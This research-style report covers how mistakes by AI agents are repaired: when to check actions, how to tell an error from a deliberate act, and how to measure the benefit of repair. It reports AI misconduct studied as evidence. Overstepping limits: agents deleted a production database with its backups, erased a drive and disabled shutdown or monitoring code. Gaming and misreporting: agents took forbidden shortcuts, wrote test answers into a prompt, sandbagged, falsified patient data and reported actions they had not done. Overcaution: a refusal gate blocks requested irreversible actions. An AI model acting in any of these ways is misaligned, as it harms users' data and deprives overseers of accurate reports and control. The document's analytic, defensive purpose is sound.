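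| Help | Corrected, all models (of 1,437 runs) | Complete recoveries, all models | Complete recoveries, GPT-6.1-sol (of 75 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22 | 12 |
| Notice | 33 | 27 | 11 |
| Location | 33 | 24 | 12 |
| Repair plan | 151 | 72 | 20 |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best model, completing 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. It made more than half of all unaided recoveries. Telling the models that they had inherited a mistake, or even which call was the mistake, made almost no difference overall. A checker that flags a completed action without explaining the problem gives the agent about as little help.

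Stronger models may need less explanation. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24% of the customer-service errors without help, 29% with a notice, 37% with the location and 42% with a plan. The researchers also gave three OpenAI models three attempts at each of the 18 customer-service errors that had a demonstrated fix. Without help, GPT-5.5 succeeded in none of its 54 attempts and GPT-6.1-sol in 27 of 54, so the ability to correct errors unaided may be improving quickly.

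The overall rates include errors that nobody can fix. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries on the 37 errors in τ²-bench and BFCL that had a demonstrated fix. Across all three settings, no model recovered from 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, at any level of help.

Many agents corrected the error but failed at the rest of the task. With a plan, Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten customer-service errors but never went on to do what the customer had asked for. In 84 of the BFCL runs with a plan, agents corrected the error at some point, but in 13 of those they later undid the correction.

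When the system already has the correction, it should probably apply it directly. The researchers tried this on 18 BFCL errors with ten open models, for a total of 180 runs per method.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No help | 3 |
| Repair plan | 27 |
| Repair plan with the exact corrective calls | 33 |
| The harness makes the correction itself | 83 |

For comparison, the same models completed 64 of 180 when they started the tasks from the beginning. In 20 runs, the agent undid the harness's correction at least once, so the system should check the corrected setting again before the agent finishes.

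### Finished tasks with the mistake still in place

In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the task's own tests, but 40 of them left the original error in place, such as a duplicate payment. An operator who checks only whether the agent finished the task would count those 40 as successes.

The agents usually didn't tell customers about the mistake either. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer in 74% of its runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. An agent that admits a mistake hasn't necessarily corrected it. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its customer-service runs but corrected it in none.

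The researchers usually ran each combination of error, model and help only once. They switched off extended reasoning for some open models and gave GPT-6.1-sol a low reasoning budget, so the models might do better with more reasoning. Most models also started from another model's history, and an agent might find its own mistakes easier or harder to repair.

Even when researchers can demonstrate a fix, the agent may not have had enough information to find it. The researchers showed how to recover completely from only four of the 18 fixable customer-service errors. All 18 errors come from 14 phone-company tasks, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of service.

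### When the chance of repair ends

For 30 of the BFCL errors, the researchers examined the original run state by state to find when a correction became impossible. In nine runs, it became impossible as soon as the agent took the wrong action. In 14, the error could still be fixed when the run ended. The remaining seven were unclear. The researchers found no run in which an error could be fixed at first but became impossible to fix at an identifiable later step.

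A check after execution would have come too late for the nine errors, even if it had run immediately. For the 14, the check could have waited until the end of the task, although a wrong setting can still do harm in the meantime. Outside a simulation, more errors probably fall between these extremes, because cancellation deadlines pass and other people act on wrong information.

"Impossible" has a strict meaning here, as one of the nine cases shows. A user asked an agent to add Zeta Corp to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist tool at that point, so it ordered one share and told the user it had added the stock. The trading system can cancel an order but can't remove it from the records. Because the researchers required a repair to restore the original records, they classed the error as impossible to fix. Most users would probably accept a cancelled order, which makes the action compensable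 in Zhai and colleagues' terms. The nine cases are therefore good evidence that exact repair can become impossible immediately, but not that the damage was always permanent.

### The PocketOS deletion

Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, describes how a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, in April 2026. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Cursor, a programming tool. It found a mismatch in some login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups, and one call erased both in nine seconds.

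The newest backup that survived was three months old. PocketOS had to rebuild its customers' bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the company could not fully recover the data from those three months.

In a message that Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, and the reports rely heavily on posts by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Business Today writes that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources, but the other two report that it acted without being asked.

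If the agent's explanation is right, it made an honest mistake about which class the action belonged to. Asking it whether the deletion was reversible would not have helped, because it believed the deletion would affect only test data. A fixed rule in the harness that treats every volume deletion as irreversible would have stopped the call whatever the agent believed. Crane also blamed Railway, whose software did not require confirmation and stored the backups on the same volume as the data.

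### Checking before or after execution

The table suggests when to check each class of action and how to repair a mistake.

| Class | When to check | How to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | After the result, if at all | Draw another action and run it |
| Reversible | Usually after execution | Inspect the result, run the inverse, then try again |
| Compensable | Before execution if compensation is expensive | Redraw, edit or defer before running the call, and have the compensating step ready |
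| Irreversible | Always before execution | Redraw, edit or defer, then ask a person if doubt remains |

Checking a reversible action after execution lets the checker see the result. This works only if the harness undoes bad actions itself, since most agents in SecondChance failed to clean up without help. For irreversible actions, the system also can't run several candidates and keep the best one unless it has a realistic copy of the environment to try them in.

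A system that is better at repairing its mistakes needs to ask less often before it acts. Suppose asking the customer a question costs the phone company 50 cents in time and annoyance, and the customer always answers correctly. A wrong roaming setting costs $40 if nobody corrects it and $2 if the system does. If the system corrects 90% of these mistakes, each one costs $5.80 on average, so asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 8.6% (0.50/5.80). If it corrects only 21%, GPT-6.1-sol's rate without help, the average cost is $32 and the threshold falls to 1.6%.

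Now suppose the agent wants to delete a record that would cost $10,000 to recreate. The threshold is 0.005%, and an operator would need about 60,000 deletions without a mistake to show that the agent's error rate is that low. The system should therefore ask every time.

Asking for confirmation is much less useful if people approve without reading. If they were no more careful than Anthropic's testers, they would approve about six of every seven wrong deletions. It is better to also make the action reversible, for example by hiding a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

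A delay helps only if someone or something checks the action in the meantime, and the delay itself can cause problems. Most emails can wait ten minutes, but if a customer asks for roaming at the airport, holding the request for an hour could leave her without data when she lands. Since the company can switch roaming off again, it makes more sense to enable it at once and check immediately afterwards that the line matches the customer's number.

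### The cost of a high bar

POLAR, Kang and colleagues' system, shows what can happen when a gate is too strict. Before each call that changes data, it looks for a way to undo the change. Developers specify in advance how each tool's effects can be reversed and how confident they are in the reversal. An exact inverse scores close to 1, a compensating action loses points for fees and other losses, and an irreversible action scores 0. A series of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks anything that scores below 0.80 and replaces the agent's message with a refusal.

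The researchers tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. POLAR raised the average score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It helped some weaker agents, such as Qwen3-8B, whose airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 out of 1. But Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest agent at the airline, saw its score fall from 0.66 to 0.54 there and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop.

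One likely reason for the losses is that customers often want something irreversible, and the gate refuses even when they have clearly asked for it. This affects good agents more, because they would usually have carried out the request correctly. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come from blocking more calls in general rather than from the search for an inverse, and that the score doesn't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

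POLAR can also ask the customer for confirmation instead of refusing. This seems a better response to a request for an irreversible action, but the researchers report no comparable results for it.

### When to ask the user

Microsoft's web agents use a more selective rule. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a critical point as a step where the agent should consult the user before acting, such as the final click of a purchase. Microsoft's earlier model never went past such points, so the user had to finish the task. The new model asks the user and then completes the step.

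Whether an agent should ask before taking an irreversible action depends on whether the user has permitted the action, fully specified the task and supplied the necessary personal information. If someone writes "Please book me a flight", the agent has to collect the missing details and ask before paying. If someone names a workshop and adds "Submit when complete", the agent should register them without asking again. During training, the researchers discarded example runs in which an agent crossed a critical point without approval.

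The researchers report that users in internal studies found the new model smoother and easier to control, but give no figures. In the main benchmarks, a fixed reply told the agent to continue without crossing a critical point, so the scores don't measure how well the agent chooses when to ask.

This rule avoids needless questions, but it would not catch the roaming mistake. The customer asked for roaming and gave her number, so the agent had permission and all the details it needed. To catch a mistake in carrying out a clear request, the question has to show what the proposed call will do. The harness could look up the line code in the call and ask, "Turn on roaming for the phone ending in 27?" If the agent writes the question, it may name the customer's phone and then enable roaming on her son's.

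An agent can often correct a mistake without asking first. When GPT-6.1-sol knew which action was wrong, it completed 11 recoveries in customer service, and in nine of them it corrected the error before telling the customer. With a plan to ask first, it completed 13, but these took a median of 15 model calls, compared with 11 for recoveries without a plan. Switching off roaming that nobody requested restores the customer's own choice, so telling her afterwards is usually enough. The agent should ask first if the correction itself can't be undone, for example if it would delete a record that looks like a duplicate.

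## Was it a mistake or a deliberate act?

A system can switch off roaming on the son's line without knowing why the agent switched it on. But knowing whether the agent misread the record or acted deliberately helps prevent the next wrong call. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post by researchers who investigate such cases, defines a bad action as a mistake if the AI caused harm without realising it, and as misalignment if the AI knowingly violated the user's intent.

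A deliberate act is not necessarily hostile. According to the post, Anthropic traced overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview to an excessive drive to complete the user's task. An agent that knowingly skips a required check to finish sooner may still be trying to produce the result the user asked for.

### Two reasons to draw again

To repair a mistake, the system needs one good action. It can get one by adding a hint, switching to another model or going back to an earlier state, and it can stop as soon as an action passes.

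To learn about the agent, an investigator needs the full distribution of its actions in the original situation. The investigator keeps the flagged action, restores the exact context, samples again with the same model and settings, and counts every draw. The sampled actions don't need to be executed. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single sample can't show why a model acted, because the model could have reasoned in many other ways from the same point. They therefore resample from chosen points in the reasoning and compare the results.

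The draws from a repair loop are poor evidence of how often the agent errs. If the system adds the hint "Use the code of the line whose number the customer gave" and the next call is right, the hint may have worked, but that result doesn't show the agent's error rate without it. If the system adds no hint and stops at the first action that passes, the log may contain just one wrong call and one right one, which is compatible with almost any error rate.

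### One repeat in ten, or ten in ten

Suppose an investigator resamples the roaming call ten times in the same situation. The investigator leaves the original call out of the total because it prompted the investigation.

If one of the ten resamples repeats the wrong line, the mistake looks random, and another resample will probably repair it. One in ten is only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 45%. If all ten repeat the wrong line, the error rate is probably at least 69%. More resampling is then a waste, and the system should change the instructions, the context or the model.

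Neither result shows whether the agent acted deliberately. An agent that takes "primary" to mean the customer's own phone will choose the wrong line by mistake in all ten redraws. A deliberate act can be rare. If an agent knowingly takes a forbidden shortcut in 13% of runs, ten redraws will contain no shortcut about a quarter of the time, and it takes 22 redraws to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

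How strongly a recurring wrong action suggests intent depends on how much more often deliberate acts recur than honest mistakes do. Suppose 1% of wrong actions are deliberate, and that 60% of deliberate acts and 30% of honest mistakes recur in all ten draws. Seeing a wrong action recur in all ten then raises the chance that it was deliberate from 1% to only about 2%. Nobody has measured these shares for real agents, so investigators look for other signs.

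### Did the action serve another aim?

The agent gains nothing by enabling roaming on the son's line, so it is much more likely to have misread something than to have acted deliberately. A shortcut is more suspicious because it saves the agent work.

In the post, researchers gave Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, a small programming job that included adding an automatic check for type errors to a library. The library already had many type errors, and the check blocked Kimi's work until it fixed them. In 13% of runs, Kimi found a workaround that violated its instructions. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, Kimi used the workaround less often, as one would expect of a model avoiding work. They also described the situation to Kimi in the third person and asked what to do. Kimi never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably understood the task.

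The reasons a model gives are less reliable. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a company's email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client used the product for surveillance of an ethnic minority, and Kimi disclosed such concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. Kimi cited many reasons, and ethics was not the one it cited most often. Yet removing the ethical content from the files lowered the rate to 35%, which was about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together, so testing one motive at a time could have missed some of them.

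### Do clearer instructions remove it?

If an agent misbehaves because it misunderstood its task, it should stop once the instructions are clear. In one case described in the post, models solving mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. The models were unsure whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown, and the behaviour, which had looked like self-preservation, disappeared when the instructions gave the shutdown priority. In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote known test answers into a prompt it was supposed to improve. It stopped when it had to state after each turn whether it risked doing so.

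This sign is useful for repair, because clearer instructions also prevent the next mistake. It is weaker evidence of intent, since an agent that knowingly bent a vague rule may obey a precise one, and an honest agent may still misread a clearer instruction.

Researchers can also disagree about the cause of the same behaviour. Aditya and Gerson found that two models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3, deliberately did badly on a test whose documentation described consequences for scoring too well. They concluded that confusion about what the user wanted explained nearly all of this underperformance. In the comments on *Why did my model do that*, a reader strongly disagreed about o3, citing more thorough experiments that also varied the consequences.

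### Did the agent conceal it?

Hiding an action suggests that the agent knew the user would object. The researchers therefore let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If Kimi was covering up its shortcuts, it should have chosen a narrow review more often after taking a shortcut, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort, and found no substantial evidence that it believed it was acting against the user's wishes. *Model Incrimination*, the 2026 paper on these experiments, warns that this lack of evidence doesn't prove much, since Kimi may, for example, have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

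A false report can also be a mistake rather than concealment. In one incident a user posted online, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved some files when it had only kept their contents in its context. The agent may have lied, or it may have confused having the text with having saved it.

Asking the agent whether it acted deliberately doesn't settle the question. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to admit to these when asked. Ordinary agents haven't had this training, but the models show that an agent's denial isn't enough to rule out a deliberate act.

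### Does the model recognise the fault when asked separately?

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether models recognise their own violations. They gave 12 models 40 simulated jobs in which following the rules meant missing a target. In one job, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that the other 25 patients' test results were probably data entry errors, and overwrote them with values that made the patients eligible.

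Language-model judges scored each run from 0 to 5, and a score of 3 or more meant an intentional violation. The share of runs with violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Each of the other 11 models then judged its own runs without being shown the other judges' verdicts. Together, they called 247 of their 298 violations (83%) unethical, with individual models ranging from 60.9% to 95.7%.

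Li and colleagues call this gap "deliberative misalignment". It shows that most models could recognise the problem in a finished run, so ignorance of the rules is not a good explanation. The agent may still not have recognised the problem while acting, because it was trying to finish a task, whereas a judge reads the whole run and uses a scoring guide to look for violations. People notice their own slips when they reread their work. If the phone company's agent had to compare its call with the account record, it would probably notice the wrong line, even if the mistake was honest.

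The measure also has no comparison group, because it covers only runs that other models had already judged unacceptable. It therefore doesn't show how often a model also judges its own acceptable runs unacceptable. The agents ran at temperature zero, with one run per version of each job, so the experiment can't show how often a violation would recur if the agents were sampled again.

*AM-Bench* (2026) instead looks at the reasoning that accompanied the action. Its judges asked three questions about whether the agent understood the situation and its consequences, and one about how it justified its choice. For five models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, misaligned actions came with partial reasoning more often than with full reasoning. One agent, for example, ignored an instruction to use a program's web page and assigned a batch of tasks through another interface because that was more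 efficient. So an agent can break a rule on purpose without fully understanding what the rule is for.

### What users reported in 2025 and 2026

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for deliberate misbehaviour outside experiments. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from what users or developers want. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. They found about 3.4 million. Language models discarded about 95% of these as unrelated and scored the rest from 0 to 9.

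The scoring instructions made mundane error the default explanation. To count, a post had to score at least 5, which required clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation that was more plausible than a mundane one. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 516 had the minimum score of 5, one scored 8, and none scored 9.

In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After a volunteer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which included no request for anything like this.

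The incidents that caused the most damage were often less suspicious. A user asked Google's Antigravity, a programming tool, to "clear the cache", and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the tool misinterpreted the instruction. They acknowledge that limited ability may better explain the database deletions and several other serious cases. Their default rule therefore did not keep all likely mistakes out of the 698, and the figure is not a count of proven scheming. (They call the incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes going against the user's wishes without hiding it.)

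Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Agents may have misbehaved more often, but people were also using more agents and may have become more likely to report problems. The researchers can't calculate an incident rate without the number of uneventful conversations.

A repair system can still sensibly assume by default that a bad action was an ordinary mistake, especially if the agent gained nothing from it. That assumption may become less safe as agents improve. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect limited ability to become a less plausible explanation for some kinds of behaviour, and *Model Incrimination* reports that frontier models strategically exploit flaws in how a task is scored, while weaker models do not.

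### Is such evidence strong enough?

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of deception and similar behaviour claim more than they show. They distinguish evidence of what a model does, what effects this has, and why it happens. A log of a forbidden action is evidence of what the model did, but a claim about intent needs evidence of why, which requires experiments that change possible causes and rule out other explanations.

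By this standard, the self-recognition measure is evidence of how models judge finished runs, but not that they knowingly broke the rules. The experiments with Kimi come closer to showing this because the researchers changed the amount of work and saw the behaviour change.

Gupta and colleagues also show how much a result can depend on the judge. They scored the same model outputs with different judges and cut-offs, and the share of "misaligned" answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

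Waiting for proof could be dangerous if a missed warning would do far more harm than a false alarm. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify monitoring and further investigation, as long as nobody presents it as settled. An operator can likewise save the evidence and restrict a risky tool before knowing whether the agent acted on purpose.

### Can a formula separate deception from confusion?

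*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) proposes a mathematical way to distinguish the two and imagines two gardening systems whose owners want native plants in a natural style. Alpha has come to equate beauty with symmetry and openly plants tulips in hexagons. Beta understands the request but prefers grass because grass needs less attention, and plants native flowers only when someone is watching.

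Let H be the owner's intended goal, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O whether someone is watching (1 if so, 0 if not). The mutual information I(X;Y) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Young describes Alpha's confusion as low I(H;A), since its goal reveals little about the owner's. Beta's deception means that its behaviour reveals less about its goal when someone is watching:

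I(A;B | O = 1) ≪ I(A;B | O = 0).

The idea is clear, but the formulas fail some simple tests. Suppose half of the customers want roaming on line 1 and half on line 2. If an agent always aims for the line the customer wants, its goal has 1 bit of mutual information with the customer's goal, which is the maximum. An agent that always aims for the other line also gets 1 bit, because mutual information measures how well one goal can be predicted from the other, not whether they agree.

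The formulas also need a range of possible goals. If an agent has one fixed goal, there is no uncertainty about that goal to reduce, so both sides of the formula for deception are zero. The roaming mistake doesn't fit either description, because the agent shares the customer's goal and only has a false belief about which code belongs to her. Young's model has no variable for such beliefs.

Young acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a language model's actual goals, and that the two failures can look identical to an observer. The remaining practical suggestion is to compare what an agent does when it is observed and when it isn't. A difference would be worth investigating, but it could have an innocent cause if the two situations also differ in their tools or instructions.

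### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Repair can hide a pattern of deliberate acts if the operator mistakes them for slips. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 13% of 1,000 runs, and a perfect checker catches each one and resamples until the action is acceptable. If the system logs only the actions it executes, none of the 130 shortcuts will appear in the log. The operator may then give the agent more freedom, or use it somewhere without the checker.

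The fix may also be too weak. The post gives the example of a model that deletes code used to monitor it. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, requiring approval for deletions should be enough. If it was deliberately disabling the monitoring, the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

Treating every mistake as an attack also causes problems. Suppose 5 of 1,000 wrong actions are deliberate, and a test for intent detects 80% of deliberate acts but also flags 10% of honest mistakes. The test flags 4 deliberate acts and about 100 honest mistakes, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. If the operator suspends the agent after each flag, nearly all the work lost to suspensions is lost over honest mistakes. Suspension may also leave the cause of the mistake in place. If the agent misreads the label "primary", relabelling the record would fix the problem, but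 suspending the agent leaves the label for the next agent to misread.

Accusations are much more often right when the operator requires several signs instead of one, provided the signs don't share the same weakness. If the operator requires two independent signs, each as accurate as this test, 24% of the accusations are right. With three, 72% are right, but the operator finds only about half of the deliberate acts. In practice, the signs are rarely independent. For instance, an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may behave unusually in every test.

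People can usually make the immediate repair before they know whether the agent acted deliberately. The company should switch off the son's roaming whatever the reason for the call, and it can investigate later if it has kept the evidence.

### What a repair system should record

According to the post, investigators need at least the full message history and a snapshot of the agent's files, because most of their methods depend on recreating the situation. Even that may not be enough if the agent used an outside service that has since changed. A repair system should therefore save the following before it changes anything:

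- the flagged action exactly as the agent proposed it, and whether it ran;
- the full context, including tool outputs and any reasoning the operator can see;
- the model version, the sampling settings and the tools available;
- the state of the files or database;
- the checker's verdict, with its score and reason.

During the repair, the harness should record every new draw, including those it rejects, and any change to the prompt, the model or the state. Otherwise, nobody can tell later which draws came from the original situation. A rollback removes the failed attempt from the agent's context, so the harness has to keep its own copy somewhere the agent can't edit. Afterwards, the record should include what the system executed, whether the result was right, and what the agent told the user.

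For the roaming call, the record would contain the wrong code, the account record with its "primary" label, and the replacement call. If the company later finds forty similar calls, all involving accounts with that label, a misunderstanding is the most likely explanation. If an agent's wrong calls instead cluster where a shortcut saves it work, the company should run the kind of tests the researchers used on Kimi.

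Saving everything can be expensive, and the records contain customers' personal data. It is reasonable to keep full records of flagged actions for a limited time, and simple counts by model version, tool and type of error for longer. The system can limit extra draws in the unchanged situation to serious or repeated cases. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found in *Would this change your answer?* that experiments which change one part of a situation can produce large amounts of data on the causes of model behaviour, so investigating saved cases need not always be slow manual work.

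## How should the benefit of repair be measured?

Suppose the phone company adds an editor for flagged calls, and the share of test tasks its agent completes rises from 75% to 77%. The improvement may be due to the editor's corrections, luck, the extra computing time, or the editor having already seen the tests. The company can tell these causes apart only if it plans the comparison in advance.

### Setting up the comparison

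The company should run the agent on the same tasks with and without repair. With 500 tasks for one version and 500 different ones for the other, the difference between the two success rates would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Using the same 500 tasks for both can reduce the margin to about 2 points, because both versions then face equally hard tasks.

The two runs of a task should also be identical up to the first flag, because otherwise they may differ before any repair takes place. The harness can save the agent's context and environment at that flag and continue twice from the saved copy, once executing the flagged action and once repairing it. Tasks without a flag need only one run.

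A third version should spend the same amount of money on fresh draws. If editing a flagged call costs 3 cents and drawing and checking a new one costs 1 cent, this version gets up to three new draws and takes the first that passes the checker. If the editor does no better than that, the company doesn't need it. (Verma's bare failure notice was a similar control, for the information in feedback.)

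In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled for the amount of training. They trained a desktop agent on 8,577 examples of recovery from mistakes, and the share of ordinary tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%. A copy trained on the same amount of text from successful runs reached 13.8%, so about 5 of the 15 points came from extra training in general.

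The versions of a repair method being compared should differ in only one respect. *CUADebug* (2026) compared several methods of rerunning failed desktop tasks, but these methods differed in how the system chose the restart point, how the prompt presented the diagnosis, and where the diagnosis came from. The researchers acknowledge that separating the effects of these differences would require matched tests.

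Finally, the company needs to compute the final score with tests that the repair loop has never used. In the earlier example, which allowed up to ten draws from a model that was right 20% of the time, 96% of cases ended with an answer that passed the tests, but only 69% ended with a right answer. The new tests should also check for leftover damage, since agents in SecondChance often finished a task with the original mistake still in place.

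### Is a gain of two points real?

Success rates before and after repair don't show how many outcomes changed. Huang's team reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. Reitich points out that these totals fit anything from no corrections and 8 new errors to 9 corrections (every wrong answer) and 17 new errors.

Suppose the phone company tests 500 tasks, and repair corrects 20 failures and spoils 10 successes. The net gain is ten tasks, or 2 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, gives the probability of such a result by luck alone. It ignores the 470 tasks with the same outcome in both versions. If repair made no difference on average, each of the other 30 would be equally likely to be a correction or a corruption, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test calculates the chance that 30 tosses split at least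 as unevenly as 20 to 10, in either direction:

p = 2·[C(30,20) + C(30,21) + … + C(30,30)]/2³⁰ ≈ 0.10

Here C(30,20) is the number of ways to choose 20 tosses out of 30. A useless repair step would produce a result like this about one time in ten, and researchers usually require less than one in twenty. The result doesn't show that repair is useless either, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −0.1 to 4.1 points.

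The same gain can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many outcomes changed.

| Corrections | Corruptions | Gain on 500 tasks | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 points | 0.002 |
| 15 | 5 | 2 points | 0.04 |
| 20 | 10 | 2 points | 0.10 |
| 60 | 50 | 2 points | 0.39 |

If repair really corrects 4% of all tasks and spoils 2%, the company needs about 1,200 tasks for an 80% chance of a significant result. With 500 tasks, it would miss the gain more than half the time. If repair corrects 3% and spoils 2%, a gain of one percentage point, the company needs about 4,000 tasks.

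Many published gains are this small. For example, the verifier that Zou and colleagues trained helped one agent solve about nine more of 500 tasks. In a single pair of runs, a net gain of nine would be statistically significant only if no more than four tasks went from success to failure.

Agents' results vary by chance, even without repair. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving 50 tasks in a 500-task test, and always solves or always fails the rest. Two runs without repair would differ on about 25 tasks, and their scores would differ by at least one percentage point more than a third of the time. A gain of one or two points on a few hundred tasks is therefore only a reason to test further, unless it recurs with other agents and tasks.

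### More runs can't replace more tasks

Running each task several times averages out random variation in the agent's results. But a company that wants to know whether repair will help on other tasks also needs to test it on many different tasks.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 simulated business workflows, such as renewing a subscription, with 20 random seeds for each combination of model, software and recovery method. In the main test, the agent's call took effect but the confirmation never arrived, so the agent couldn't tell whether to try again. One recovery method repeated the call, and another added an idempotency key, a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In trials that the agents could complete without the fault, keys raised the success rate from 42.8% to 53.5%.

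Each method had 802 such trials. Treating them as independent would give a p-value of about 0.00002. Sah and colleagues instead resampled whole workflows, which gave a confidence interval from 0 to 24 points and an adjusted p-value of 1.00. All 86 additional successes came from three workflows. In most of the others, the server either didn't support keys or already prevented duplicates another way. In a different set of 12 workflows, keys might help in only one or in as many as ten.

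### Counting cost, delay and harm

The company should report the resources used in all runs, including failed ones. Otherwise, an agent that gives up early may look efficient. It should also measure time and tool calls as well as tokens. In UndoBench, runs with a fault used 1% more input tokens and 11% more output tokens than normal runs, but they took 29% longer and made 56% more tool calls.

Average delay can hide long waits. If repair adds a minute to 5% of tasks, the average rises by only three seconds, but one customer in twenty waits a minute longer.

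Counting all errors equally can be even more misleading. Suppose each of the 20 corrections saves $5 and nine of the ten corruptions cost $5 each, but the tenth deletes a record that costs $10,000 to recreate. Repair then fixes twice as many errors as it causes but loses the company almost $10,000.

If no such deletion happens in 500 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Deletions at that rate would cost an average of $60 per task, while the ten net corrections are worth 10 cents per task. An experiment of this size can't show that a repair step is safe to use on irreversible actions, however large the average gain.

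### Do measured rates hold on new tasks?

An operator measures the correction and corruption rates to predict what repair will do later. Reitich's arithmetic experiment used rates from two sets of problems to predict how accurate Mistral would be on a third set after reading Llama's solutions. When the third set had the same mix of difficulty as the first two, the predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

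Reitich then reweighted the third set so that only one of the five difficulty levels counted at a time. The same rates, pooled over all levels, were now off by 7.1 points on average. Using separate rates for each level reduced this to 3.8 points. The pooled rates had done well on the original mix partly because errors at different levels cancelled out.

The phone company could run into the same problem. Suppose its customers have simple or business accounts, with these results in the experiment:

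| Account | Right without repair | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Effect of repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 95% | 60% | 1% | +2.1 points |
| Business | 60% | 20% | 20% | −4.0 points |

If 90% of requests come from simple accounts, repair raises overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The pooled correction and corruption rates are 41% and 2.2%. If business accounts later make up half of all requests, these rates predict a gain of 7.5 points, but repair would actually lower accuracy by 1 point.

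Useful groups are often harder to find than in this example. Reitich compared six visible features of school mathematics problems, such as the length of the question. The number of sentences separated the problems best, with a predicted loss only for the longest ones. But Reitich picked this feature after seeing the results for all six, so the finding needs a test on new problems.

Combining the rates of separate steps may also predict the final accuracy poorly. When Reitich chained the rates of two successive steps, the predicted accuracy for one kind of problem was off by 12 points with rates pooled across kinds and by 2 points with separate rates for each kind. These experiments used small models, but measuring the whole repair loop at once avoids the problem for any model.

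### What recovery benchmarks measure

A team could also use an existing benchmark. The table draws on a comparison by Dokme and colleagues, in which only their own benchmark, SecondChance, meets all their criteria.

| Benchmark | Source of errors | Same starting state for every agent? | Correction scored apart from task success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecondChance | Agents' own mistakes | Yes | Yes |
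| CUA-Recovery | Agents' own mistakes | Not in the main comparison | Partly |
| UndoBench | Injected faults | Same workflow and fault, but the agent's own earlier steps | Yes |
| Lost in Recovery | Injected errors | No | Yes |

Injected errors are easier to study because the researchers know what went wrong and when. But these errors can differ greatly from the mistakes agents make by themselves. Hu and colleagues examined 619 failed desktop runs and traced 57% of the mistakes to planning or to misreading the screen. The median mistake became visible only 17 steps later, whereas an injected error such as a lost confirmation produces an error message at once.

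In UndoBench, agents using small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal trials. When the confirmation of a call was lost, they succeeded in 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Repeating the call duplicated its effect, for example by charging a customer twice, in 53.3% of trials. Two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did worse and succeeded in about 21% of such trials when they repeated the call. The newer models succeeded in 78% when the fault came before the call took effect, and in 97% when every server recognised repeated requests.

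For CUA-Recovery, Hu and colleagues restored the failed runs at points up to 25 steps after the mistake, which gave 2,250 starting states. Agents continued from there without being warned of the mistake. At best, an agent noticed the mistake in 44.0% of cases and completed the task in 25.5%. The 25.5% counts a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Noticing the mistake made little difference. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of the runs in which the agent noticed it succeeded, compared with 12.2% of the rest.

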